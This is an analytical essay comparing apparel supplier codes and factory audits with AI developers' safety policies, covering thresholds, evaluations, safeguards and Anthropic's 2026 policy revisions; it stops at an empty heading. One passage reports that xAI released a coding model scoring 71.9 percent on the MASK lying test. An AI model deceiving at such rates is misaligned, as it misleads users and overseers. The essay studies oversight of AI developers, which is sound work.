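# Where the comparison between apparel supplier codes and AI companies' safety policies breaks down

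## What are supplier codes and AI safety policies, and why are they compared?

A supplier code is a clothing brand's written set of rules on pay, hours, safety and union rights for the separately owned factories that make its goods. An AI safety policy is a document in which an AI developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, sets out which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Brands adopted supplier codes in the 1990s under pressure from activists who publicised sweatshop conditions. AI developers have published safety policies since September 2023. Companies in both industries wrote these documents largely voluntarily, and some critics of the AI policies predict that they will disappoint as supplier codes did.

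### How a supplier code works

Apparel brands design and sell clothes, but few make them. *A Review of Private Regulation* (Esbenshade, 2012), which surveyed a decade of research, reported that brands contract out all their production, with very few exceptions. They draw on a sector of 200,000 to 300,000 exporting factories. Contracts are short, and a factory typically sews for several brands at once, none of which buys most of its output. The workers are employed by the factory owner, so a brand uses a supplier code to promise its customers decent conditions for people it doesn't employ.

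Nike's programme follows the usual sequence. Suppliers must follow its code and accept inspection to do business with the company (Nike, 2025). A new factory must earn a Bronze rating, the minimum, before it starts full production, according to Nike's *Responsible Supply Chain*. Social audits come next. A social audit is an inspection of a factory against a supplier code, and the brand or the factory usually pays for it. In the version Nike describes, the factory first assesses itself. An approved verifier then walks through the plant, interviews a sample of workers in confidence, talks to managers and reads the records.

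Most social audits are brief and fairly cheap. Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022), which drew on interviews with 20 current or former auditors, explains that audits last a few days at most factories and that managers often know the date in advance. It also cites research on one large manufacturer that supplied 70 brands, where an audit cost between $645 and $3,700 and the brand made the factory pay in nearly half the cases. The auditor reports to whoever paid and can suggest corrections but cannot impose them. The report normally stays private.

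After a bad audit, the factory agrees to a corrective plan, sometimes with the brand's help, and someone checks again later. A factory that doesn't fix the problems risks losing orders. Nike lists "potential termination of the supplier" among its sanctions for such factories, and says it reduces orders gradually when it leaves. Transparentem's *Hidden Harm* (2021), an investigation of how factories deceive auditors, calls audits high-risk undertakings for suppliers because a buyer that reads of violations may tighten its oversight or stop buying from the factory. It is less clear how often brands actually drop suppliers. Nike reports that 90 percent of the facilities in its extended supply chain met its basic standards in the 2025 financial year, but doesn't say alongside that figure how many factories it has dropped.

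### How an AI safety policy works

The idea behind AI safety policies is that if a company declares it unsafe to train a model with certain abilities until certain protections exist, it gives itself a pressing reason to build those protections in time. One of the people who developed the idea in 2023 recalls this reasoning in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. That work took place with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own policies, and four more joined later.

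Each policy starts from thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological threat. To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, the developer runs evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do or tends to do. For an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices and tested whether it could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen.

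If the model has reached the threshold, the developer's policy requires safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without restrictions. Others limit what users can get out of the model once it is on sale. Under OpenAI's policy, a model at the High threshold needs safeguards before release, while a model at the higher "Critical" threshold needs them even during development. The developer then decides whether to release the model, hold it back or stop developing it. All the developers also keep the right to revise their policies.

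METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is the fullest comparison of AI companies' safety policies. It covers the twelve companies that had published one by December 2025 and records which of nine elements each policy contains.

| Element | Policies with it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on a released model | 12 |
| Some form of internal or outside oversight | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
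| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds | 9 |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Evaluations designed to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

All twelve companies with policies had provided for changing them, and three had set no thresholds. Only six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) had thresholds together with conditions for halting both release and development. These counts overstate the companies' commitments in one respect, because METR recorded whether a policy contained an element, not how firmly it bound the company. For example, METR counts xAI among the nine companies with thresholds, though its policy describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six other companies, including Mistral and Zhipu,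 that had promised a policy at Seoul or afterwards but had not yet produced one.

By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller versions of their safety policies. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still judged that these had "weak teeth" because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. METR's table is based on version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten.

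Events at Anthropic in autumn 2026 illustrate how the steps fit together in practice and how much judgement they involve. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns AI that speeds up AI research itself. Anthropic counts it as met if, among other conditions, the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Five days later Anthropic told investors in a regulatory filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones (filing quoted in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging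 Indicators*, 2026). In a document dated the day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold.

For this threshold, Anthropic's policy lists measures such as keeping and analysing logs of all critical AI development work and having at least one outside expert review its risk reports. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that on 30 November chief executive Dario Amodei then announced a delay in pretraining the company's next model, the first long stage of building it, until at least January. The delay was at least six weeks, and Amodei wanted the time to improve security around the weights and alignment (making the model behave as intended). He said that no specific incident had prompted it, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*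 (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A developer can therefore hold back, but Anthropic set the threshold, decided when it had reached it and chose how long to wait.

### The argument from analogy

People who distrust AI safety policies on the strength of the sweatshop record seldom spell the argument out. A fair version would run like this:

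Premise 1: Supplier codes were voluntary, the companies wrote them, and the checks on them were weak.

Premise 2: Supplier codes changed little in the factories.

Premise 3: AI safety policies are also voluntary, company-written and weakly checked.

Conclusion: We should expect AI safety policies to change little.

Premise 2 has good support, at least as a summary. Esbenshade concluded that "change on the ground has been minimal", while acknowledging some progress on child labour, legally required wages and factory safety. Premise 1 needs a small correction because private monitoring of garment factories began in Los Angeles in 1992 within a US Department of Labor programme that penalised brands for using contractors who broke the law. The codes that later spread around the world fit the premise better.

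Premise 3 is mostly right but is becoming less so. The critics have a strong case on authorship. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project objects that the companies write the standards and then grade their own work against them. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI welcomed the risk reports that Anthropic introduced in 2026 but noted that they still rely largely on what the company reports about itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve companies' policies, found commitments so vague that outsiders could hardly tell whether a company had kept them. A company that copied the best practice of every rival would have scored 54 percent, three times the median of about 18 percent.

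AI safety policies are no longer purely voluntary, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The law changed the policies' legal status, though perhaps it changed their substance less. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding bills had failed and that the ones that became law resembled what the industry was already doing.

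Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion needs a fourth, usually unstated, which is that supplier codes changed little *because* they were voluntary, company-written and weakly checked. If they changed little for some other reason that is absent from AI development, the shared features give little support to the conclusion. If that other reason is also present in AI development, the pessimists are right but have given the wrong explanation.

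Little published work helps settle this, because few writers have compared supplier codes directly with AI safety policies. Writers who look for lessons in other campaigns mostly turn to fair trade labelling or to farm animal welfare, where campaigners won pledges from food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The animal welfare record is much more encouraging than the sweatshop record, but it may make the prospects for AI look better than they are. A food company can work out what cage-free eggs will cost it, whereas an AI developer that stops to build a safeguard cannot set an upper limit on what it might lose to a rival. Fair trade is a less encouraging precedent, because weaker certificates multiplied once large companies joined in.

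### When a difference matters

A difference between the apparel and AI industries matters to the sweatshop comparison only if the cause of the result in apparel depended on a feature that AI lacks. Most differences between the industries would be irrelevant, so listing them would not be enough to reject the comparison.

Researchers attribute the poor results of supplier codes partly to the low prices and short deadlines that brands impose on factories, and to auditors' dependence on the companies they inspect. Neither cause depends on the product being physical, as clothes are and software is not. A bank that hired the cheapest contractor abroad to answer its customers' emails, and sent an inspector for a day at the contractor's expense, would have the same trouble with its own code of conduct. Physical goods do differ in that customs officers can stop a shipment of shirts at a port but cannot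 stop a model. That power would tend to make supplier codes work better, so its absence is no reason to hope that AI policies will do better than the codes did.

One conflict does seem to depend on the brand and the factory having different owners. The brand sets both the standard and the price, and the factory bears the cost of meeting them. Esbenshade found that factories had little or no assurance that improvements would win them longer-term business. If one company owned both the brand and the factory, this conflict would disappear, or at least move inside the company. An AI developer is in that position, since it writes its safety policy for itself.

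This does not yet favour the AI policies. Common ownership removes the pressure on the supplier, but it also removes the buyer who could take orders elsewhere. If supplier codes failed for several reasons, each sufficient on its own, removing one would not have prevented the failure. AI development may also have causes of failure that the garment trade never had. Those could make the pessimistic conclusion true, but the sweatshop record would not be evidence for it.

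Six differences look as if they might pass the test:

- Whom the rules bind. A brand writes its code for other companies' factories, and an AI developer writes its policy for itself.
- Who can penalise a breach. A brand can withdraw its orders from a factory, and it is unclear who holds a comparable power over an AI developer.
- Who can see a breach. An inspector can walk through a factory, whereas most of the evidence about an unreleased model sits inside the company that made it.
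- When the harm comes. Unpaid overtime is a continuing harm, one that is happening now and that people can observe. AI safety policies deal mainly with prospective harm, which has not happened yet and may never happen.
- Whether one firm's compliance is enough. A factory that pays its workers properly has helped them whatever the factory next door does. Anthropic argues that the risk from AI depends on what all the leading developers do.
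- Who can report a breach. Garment workers suffer the violations themselves and can describe them, but most of the people whom an AI catastrophe would hurt have never worked for an AI company.

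## What did apparel supplier codes change in factories, and what limited them?

Conditions improved in some factories covered by supplier codes, but researchers who gained access to brands' own audit records found that the improvement was limited. Many of those records were also false, so nobody can say exactly how much changed. The clearest gains in pay came in Indonesia in the 1990s, when brands signed codes under pressure from a public campaign while the government was raising the minimum wage. All this evidence concerns continuing harms such as low pay, long hours and blocked exits, so it doesn't show whether codes could prevent a disaster such as the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza factory building.

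### What the audit records show

Nike closed its American shoe factories in the early 1980s. By the mid-2000s, more than 800 supplier factories with over 600,000 workers made its products, while Nike employed about 24,000 people. Nike gave researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology access to its audit files. *Does monitoring improve labor standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2007) uses audits of over 800 of these suppliers in 51 countries, from 1998 to 2005, to examine whether inspecting factories against Nike's code led them to improve.

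In a working paper, Locke, Qin and Brause (2006) concluded that monitoring alone produced only limited results, despite considerable effort and spending by Nike. Conditions seemed to improve significantly where suppliers also got better at scheduling their work and at raising quality and efficiency. This doesn't prove that better management caused the improvement, since well-run factories may have been the most willing to change. But it fits the limits of inspection, because recording that people worked 70 hours last week doesn't reduce the orders the factory has to finish next week.

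The number of violations in a report can also change when nothing in the factory has. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) examined 16,795 audits that one large auditing firm conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Garments were among the most common products. The researchers compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories, such as size or industry, could not explain the results. The firm said it assigned staff by language, availability and the need for a qualified lead auditor, so it is unlikely that tougher auditors were sent to worse factories.

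The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. Several things that should have made no difference changed that number:

| Difference between audits | Change in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, not the brand | 8% fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
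| Best-trained member had taken seven more courses | About 1 more violation |

More experienced teams also recorded more violations, though each extra year added less than the one before. A graduate degree made no detectable difference.

Each of these effects is small, but the change over repeated audits was much larger. By a factory's fourth audit, auditors recorded about 2.8 fewer violations than at its first. Factories may have fixed the problems that earlier audits exposed, or they may have learned what auditors look for, and the count of recorded violations can't show which. Short and colleagues also left union rights out of the count because auditors interpret those rules differently from country to country.

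Research by Sarosh Kuruvilla, a labour relations scholar at Cornell University, gives some reason to suspect that factories were learning to pass audits. The Conversation's *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working* describes a Cornell analysis of 40,458 audits in 13 countries, which found about 45 percent of them unreliable. In China and India, which supplied 31,652 of the audits, more than half were unreliable. The rate in the other 11 countries must have been below about 30 percent, so the overall figure partly reflects two very large exporters. In one case, an auditing firm judged the same supplier very differently within the same period.

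The unreliable audits showed shorter working weeks and much better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones did. Because these errors were not random, even a sample of this size does not average them out, and anyone who reads a trend off the data will tend to think that factories are better than they are. The researchers obtained the records under non-disclosure agreements, which makes it hard for outsiders to check how they sorted reliable audits from unreliable ones.

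In *Field opacity and practice-outcome decoupling*, Kuruvilla, Liu and colleagues (2020) studied a global apparel supplier and a global home products retailer to see whether brands' practices improved conditions for workers. They use "decoupling" to mean that brands carry on with codes, audits and scores but conditions do not improve in response. According to Harvard Business School's short summary of the study, published under the same title, violations on wages, hours, overtime pay or social security contributions in the Chinese factories were not predicted by a factory's audit score, the share of its output that the buyer took or the number of years it had supplied that buyer. The factory's own characteristics mattered more, and foreign-owned, larger and more remote factories had fewer violations.

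Kuruvilla's explanation, developed in a 2021 book, is that the whole system is opaque. Brands cannot see how factories behave. Factories follow several codes at once, under different national laws, so even an honest brand struggles to work out which of its measures had any effect. Riles's review of the book, *Why do labor standards in global supply chains fail to improve?* (2021), reports that factory wages had risen over time and were consistently above the legal minimum, but still fell short of the living wage that most codes require. Wages usually rise in a growing economy anyway, so the increase is weak evidence that the codes raised pay.

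### Campaigns that raised pay

Indonesia is the best counterexample to this poor record. In *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism*, Harrison and Scorse (2010) compared wage growth at foreign-owned and exporting firms in the targeted regions and industries before and after anti-sweatshop campaigns began. They found large real wage increases. Investment and profits fell somewhat and smaller plants were more likely to close, but they found no significant effect on employment.

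The Indonesian government also doubled the minimum wage in real terms during this period, in response to a US threat to withdraw tariff privileges over workers' rights. In an earlier draft, *Moving Up or Moving Out?*, Harrison and Scorse (2004) separated the effect of the minimum wage from that of activism by using the fact that the minimum wage applied to all manufacturing, whereas activists concentrated on textiles, clothing and footwear. They estimated that the higher minimum raised unskilled workers' real pay by about 25 percent between 1990 and 1996. In the three industries that activists targeted, unskilled pay rose a further 10 to 20 percent compared with other exporting or foreign-owned plants. Something else might have raised pay in those industries during the same years, but the result held after the researchers controlled for changes in output, technology, productivity and exchange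 rates.

Pressure from abroad raised the pay of some very poor workers by amounts that would have mattered to them, but it is less clear that supplier codes caused the increase. The campaigns forced companies such as Nike to sign codes, but they also brought those companies press coverage, and the number of articles about sweatshops in major newspapers more than quadrupled during the 1990s. The study measures the effect of the campaigns as a whole, and a brand that feared more coverage might have raised wages without a code.

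### When a factory gains by cheating

To explain when firms give in to such pressure, the 2004 draft borrows a model that the economists Ashenfelter and Smith published in 1979 about minimum wage laws. Let C be the money an employer saves by breaking the rule, p the chance of being caught, and F the penalty. An employer who is caught has to pay the proper wage after all and also pays the penalty. Obeying is then the more profitable choice only if

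p × F > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + F).

The model fits a supplier code if lost orders replace the fine. Suppose a factory saves $100,000 a year by underpaying overtime and would lose $300,000 in profit if a brand found out and left. It has a financial reason to comply only if its chance of being caught is above 25 percent. If tighter deadlines double the cost of complying to $200,000, that chance must exceed 40 percent. If the cost stays at $100,000 but the brand buys so little that losing it would cost the factory only $60,000, the chance must exceed about 63 percent.

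Conscience, habit and local inspectors also influence real managers. But the model helps distinguish several explanations that people tend to group together as "weak enforcement", because they involve different parts of the inequality.

### Low prices and short deadlines

Brands' own orders made their codes expensive for factories to obey. Riles reports Kuruvilla's finding that brands' compliance departments tend to be short of money, separate from the departments that place orders, and unable to influence them much. One employee of the brand negotiates a low price and an early delivery date with a factory, while another tells the same factory to limit overtime.

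Suppose a factory can sew 2,000 shirts in an eight-hour day and a brand wants 50,000 in 20 working days. The factory has to make 2,500 a day, which takes ten hours at the same pace. The manager could hire more people, but contracts are short and there may be no work for them next month. If the manager turns down the order, another factory will take it. The remaining option is overtime, and if the brand's price doesn't cover the overtime rate, the manager also has a reason to underpay workers for the extra hours. The brand has then helped cause the violation its auditor reports.

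In the Nike study, conditions improved where suppliers planned their work better, which supports the scheduling part of this explanation. The evidence about price is less direct. Wages above the legal minimum but below a living wage are what one would expect if brands demanded a living wage in their codes but did not pay for it, though other explanations are possible.

This problem depends on separate ownership, because the company that sets the deadline is not the one that pays for the overtime.

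### Several brands in one factory

A factory that sews equal amounts for five brands risks only a fifth of its sales when one of them objects to its overtime. Each brand also has little incentive to pay for improvements, because four competitors use the same production lines and would benefit without contributing.

When brands share a factory, the factory also has to follow several codes. Locke and colleagues cite a 2003 World Bank estimate of more than 1,000 corporate codes. Suppliers complained of "monitoring fatigue" from repeated audits each year, and of codes that contradicted one another. Some codes specified the exact position of fire extinguishers, so factories moved them depending on which brand's auditor was coming, which probably made no one safer.

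In the Chinese factories Kuruvilla studied, those that sold more of their output to one buyer did not follow that buyer's code more closely. This weakens the case that the main problem was each buyer's small share of a factory's output. Perhaps even the bigger customers there were too small to matter, or perhaps buyers with real power over a factory preferred to use it to get lower prices.

This problem depends on many brands sharing many factories.

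### Falsified records and coached workers

The factory keeps the time sheets and payroll that the auditor checks, so it can keep an accurate set for its own use and prepare a second set showing shorter hours and correct overtime pay. Managers can tell workers what to say in interviews and keep underage workers away for the day. Experienced auditors know some of these tricks. According to Short and colleagues, they learn to detect child labour even when no children are present, and the auditing firm ran courses on spotting payroll manipulation.

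Factories can also hire consultants, and Kuruvilla describes some in China who coach factories through audits even when conditions there break the code. *The Politics of Code Enforcement and Implementation* (Kim, 2013) found that enforcement in Vietnam's clothing and shoe factories was full of conflict and attempts at evasion.

False records lower a factory's chance of being caught, but they also cause harm that the simple model leaves out. A brand that believes a false report has no reason to change its prices or deadlines. And if half of the audits in a country are unreliable, a brand comparing two factories there may well pull its orders from the one that told the truth. After a few such cases, honest managers will probably notice that factories with false records keep their customers.

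An announced audit gives the factory several weeks to prepare, but in the study of 16,795 audits, auditors found only 0.2 more violations on average when they came unannounced, a difference small enough to be chance. One possible reason is that a factory that always keeps a second set of books doesn't need much warning. The Cornell researchers in The Conversation recommended getting information from workers and unions instead, because they know the real hours even when the time sheets are false.

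Separate ownership also matters here in a different way, because the brand has to rely on factory records that another company keeps.

### Auditors who need the business

Auditing firms sell a service, and a firm that finds many violations may not be hired again. Locke and colleagues cite the scandal over Ernst & Young's audit of a Nike supplier in Vietnam as an example of how auditors could have an incentive to go easy on wages, overtime and safety. In 2012 auditors certified a factory in Pakistan to a respected labour standard, and a few weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers. Some were trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows, which the standard forbade. The case doesn't show whether the auditors certified the factory because they depended on clients for work, were careless or were deceived.

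Auditors recorded an average of 5.9 violations when factories paid for the audit and 6.5 when brands paid. This 8 percent difference is better evidence that money matters, but it looks too small to explain much. If who paid were the only problem, a brand could almost solve it by paying for audits itself.

That study may not have captured all the commercial pressure on auditors. Every audit in it came from one commercial firm, which needed repeat business whoever was paying, and a pressure that affected all its audits equally would not show up in a comparison between them. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, compared four ways of staffing audits at a global apparel brand and found that the brand's own inspectors did higher-quality audits, measured by the violations they recorded. But in-house inspectors depend on the brand for their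 salaries, so they might be strict with factories and much less strict about the brand's deadlines.

The feature at work is a paying client, who has an interest in the result and can choose a different auditor next year.

### Leaving instead of fixing

To help a factory fix serious violations, a brand may have to pay it more, order earlier or commit to a longer contract. When many factories can make the same shirt, switching suppliers is often cheaper. The brand's supplier list then looks better, but the workers whose complaints started the process may lose their jobs.

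Brands were used to moving production between countries. Nike first bought shoes from Japan, shifted to South Korea and Taiwan as Japanese costs rose, and later urged its suppliers to open plants in Indonesia, China and Vietnam. Nike moved to cut costs, but a factory owner who had watched this would have had little reason to spend money on improvements that might take years to pay off. Kuruvilla also found that brands kept buying from countries that do not support union rights, although bargaining between workers and managers was among the most effective ways to improve conditions.

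Compliance brought factories some reward. Distelhorst and Locke's *Does Compliance Pay?* studied more than 2,000 exporting establishments in 36 countries and found that reaching compliance was associated with a 4 percent increase in a buyer's annual purchases, mostly in apparel. This suggests that brands did not ignore their own audits altogether. Still, the extra orders might not cover the cost of proper overtime pay, and a factory could win the same orders by convincingly falsifying its records.

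The codes were enforced mainly by the brand's threat to stop buying from a factory. But leaving punished the factory without fixing its problems, and the fear of losing a customer encouraged managers to hide problems that a more patient brand might have helped them solve. Brands could make this threat freely because they did not own the factories and had many others to choose from.

### Which features the causes depend on

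These causes made one another worse. Low prices gave factories a reason to cheat, false records hid the cheating, and dependent auditors were less likely to uncover it. The studies don't show how much each cause contributed, or whether removing any one of them would have been enough. The Indonesian case suggests that failure wasn't inevitable. Brands there also bought from separately owned factories and could move their orders to other countries, yet pay rose when campaigners made low wages harmful to the brands themselves.

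| Cause of failure | Effect on the factory's choice | Feature of the industry it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Brands demanded low prices and fast delivery while asking for better conditions | Complying cost more | Separate owners: the brand set the terms and the factory paid for the standard |
| Each brand bought only part of a factory's output | Losing one brand hurt less | Many brands sharing many factories |
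| Factories falsified records and coached workers | Cheating was harder to detect | Separate owners: the brand relied on another company's records and on short visits |
| Auditors depended on those they inspected or on the brands that hired them | Auditors reported fewer violations | A paying client with an interest in the result |
| Brands could move orders instead of fixing problems | Long-term improvements were risky and hiding problems was safer | Separate owners, and many factories able to do the same work |

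## Does it matter that an AI developer writes its safety policy for itself?

A brand writes a supplier code for other companies to follow, whereas an AI developer writes, interprets and revises a safety policy that it must follow itself. This removes several of the causes that kept supplier codes from working, because no weaker partner has to pay for the standard. But the developer, unlike a garment factory, can also change a rule that becomes burdensome. AI safety policies are probably easier to keep than supplier codes when the burden is small, but less likely to hold when it is large.

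### What common ownership removes

Brands could demand a living wage in their codes without covering it in the prices they paid, because the factory bore the cost. An AI developer that promises safeguards and sets an early release date has to fund the safeguards and meet the date itself. Anthropic's record gives some evidence that having one company responsible for both helps. Its policy required stronger protections for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. To comply, the company built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and activated the new protections in May 2025. Anthropic (2026), which announced a rewritten policy, reported that the company had done this at reasonable cost. This is the company's own account, but the result it describes compares well with the garment industry's record on the living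 wage.

Some of the conflict remains inside the company. Anthropic concedes that its safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities" and may require sacrifices from several teams. Compliance staff at apparel brands had much the same conflict with the colleagues who placed orders, and had little influence over them.

Each apparel brand had little leverage over a factory it shared with other brands. An AI developer doesn't have this problem, because it controls all of its own training and releases. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a model goes ahead. A developer also can't switch to another supplier, as brands did when fixing a factory was too much trouble, because it does the work itself.

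A brand can claim that a factory deceived it. An AI developer keeps its own records, so it can't make that excuse for what its staff did, but it may still not know what its model can do. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, though passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to assess the risk, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

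### The company as judge of its own case

When the evidence is this unclear, a lot depends on who decides. Two weeks before it rewrote its policy, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It acknowledged that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first policy, has described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because the opposite finding could force a slowdown. The Midas Project, which quotes him, adds that he did not think Anthropic's judgments had been unreasonable. A factory manager feels a similar pressure to record a 48-hour week but doesn't set the rules for counting hours.

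xAI took more obvious liberties. In August 2025 it published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later, according to the Midas Project, it released a coding model that had scored 71.9 percent, and explained that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

A developer that breaks its own rule can also change the rule, which a factory can't do when it exceeds the 60-hour limit in a supplier code. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. It disclosed the lapse, judged that the delay posed minimal risk, and extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. Anthropic may well have been right that six months gives better tests.

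Ashenfelter and Smith's model of the cheating employer, with its saving C, chance of detection p and penalty F, needs one more term to cover this. Let R be what it costs a developer to revise the rule openly, in bad press, resignations and lost trust. The developer gains by obeying only if

C < p × (C + F) and C < R.

Suppose a safeguard would delay a model and cost the company $500 million, while revising the rule that requires it would cost $100 million. The company then does better to revise the rule, even if a breach would certainly be detected and fined $10 billion. Inspectors and fines can deter the company from breaking the rule, but not from revising it. A factory has practically no way to revise the rule, because it has no say in the brand's code. Open revision is better in one respect than a factory's second set of books, since everyone can see the revision and object.

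### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

From 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI describes. Anthropic's summary of the 2024 version called this "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The promise applied regardless of what rivals did, although Anthropic always described the policy as a living document that it would revise.

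Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates the measures that Anthropic plans to take regardless of other companies from the stronger measures that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the stronger measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| | Versions 1.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause development and deployment | Delay in certain situations that depend on rivals |
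| How far to reduce risk | To an acceptable level, whatever rivals do | As far as the company's own plan goes, with a stricter standard recommended to the industry |
| Status of planned safeguards | Requirements for training and launching models | Partly public goals, on which the company grades itself |
| Reporting on overall risk | Reports on capabilities and safeguards, from 2024 | A risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

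Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no rival is close behind. In the second, all the relevant rivals can make strong arguments that their models are safe, and Anthropic has to match them. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

The new version is stricter about disclosure. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because rivals' models pose similar dangers anyway, the risk report must be approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees appoint some of the directors. The company also promises to disclose when it thinks its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms. A comparable change to a supplier code would replace a limit on overtime with a duty to publish the hours worked and justify them.

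Anthropic gave three reasons. Its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected, which weakened its case to governments and other companies. The political climate had turned against regulation. And it might be impossible for one company to meet the higher safety levels alone; Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged in a report that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose. It also argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers could set the pace, though it acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

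A promise that nobody can keep isn't worth much, and announcing a change is more honest than quietly lowering the standard. But Anthropic replaced its promise before reaching the levels where it expected the most trouble, so nobody will find out whether it would have paused there.

In the Midas Project's view, Anthropic had abandoned the core of the strongest commitment any leading developer had made. It points to a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors behind billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate commitments that cut their returns. The revision fits this prediction, but it fits Anthropic's explanation about equally well, since both imply that a company will drop a promise that would leave it too far behind its competitors. California's law did not prevent the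 change, because Anthropic complies with it through a separate, thinner document.

Anthropic has replied that it can still stop. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances it thought appropriate, and in the July version of its policy it writes that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Amodei, the chief executive, has also defended the company on its record. *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he cited a decision to hold back a model called Mythos for four months and a refusal to serve companies under Chinese control. If his account is right, these were real sacrifices, and they count as evidence about the people now running Anthropic. But this wording doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing, and its managers can change.

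### What happened when a threshold came close

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026. Some changes tightened the policy and others loosened it. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. In July it stopped promising to show fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, and promised instead to show them to at least 200 employees. It explained that some information was too sensitive to circulate more widely in a growing company.

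The July version also narrowed the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If AI tools doubled the pace of progress while other factors, such as a chip shortage, halved it, overall progress would look normal. Anthropic decided that this would not count as crossing the threshold, since there would be a strong case for expecting the trend to continue and not accelerate. That reading is defensible, but Anthropic adopted it when its own figures were close to the threshold. Zinner reports that METR, the outside reviewer, calculated that the figures in Anthropic's unpublished August report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, so close to the doubling the policy requires that the definition can decide whether the threshold is crossed.

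Even so, Anthropic did not rewrite its policy to avoid the problem. *Anthropic: We May Imminently Cross Our Own Red Line*, a briefing by Ghosts in the Machine (2026), reported on 3 November that the company's prospectus left open the possibility of doing so. A week later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. A company trying to avoid its own rules could have waited to disclose this, particularly while preparing to sell shares to the public.

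Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's policy, meeting the threshold for dramatically faster AI research triggered required safeguards, and Anthropic would have had to pause if it couldn't provide them. Under the current version, Anthropic has a list of planned measures and a good deal of discretion. Amodei then used that discretion to delay the next model's pretraining by at least six weeks. He also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

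*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes such voluntary actions as first steps that Anthropic hopes to formalise over time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thought the 14-day wait so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. Even over six generations of models, the waits would add up to only 12 weeks. The six-week delay is a larger sacrifice, but no rule required it, so the next chief executive would be free not to make it.

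### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

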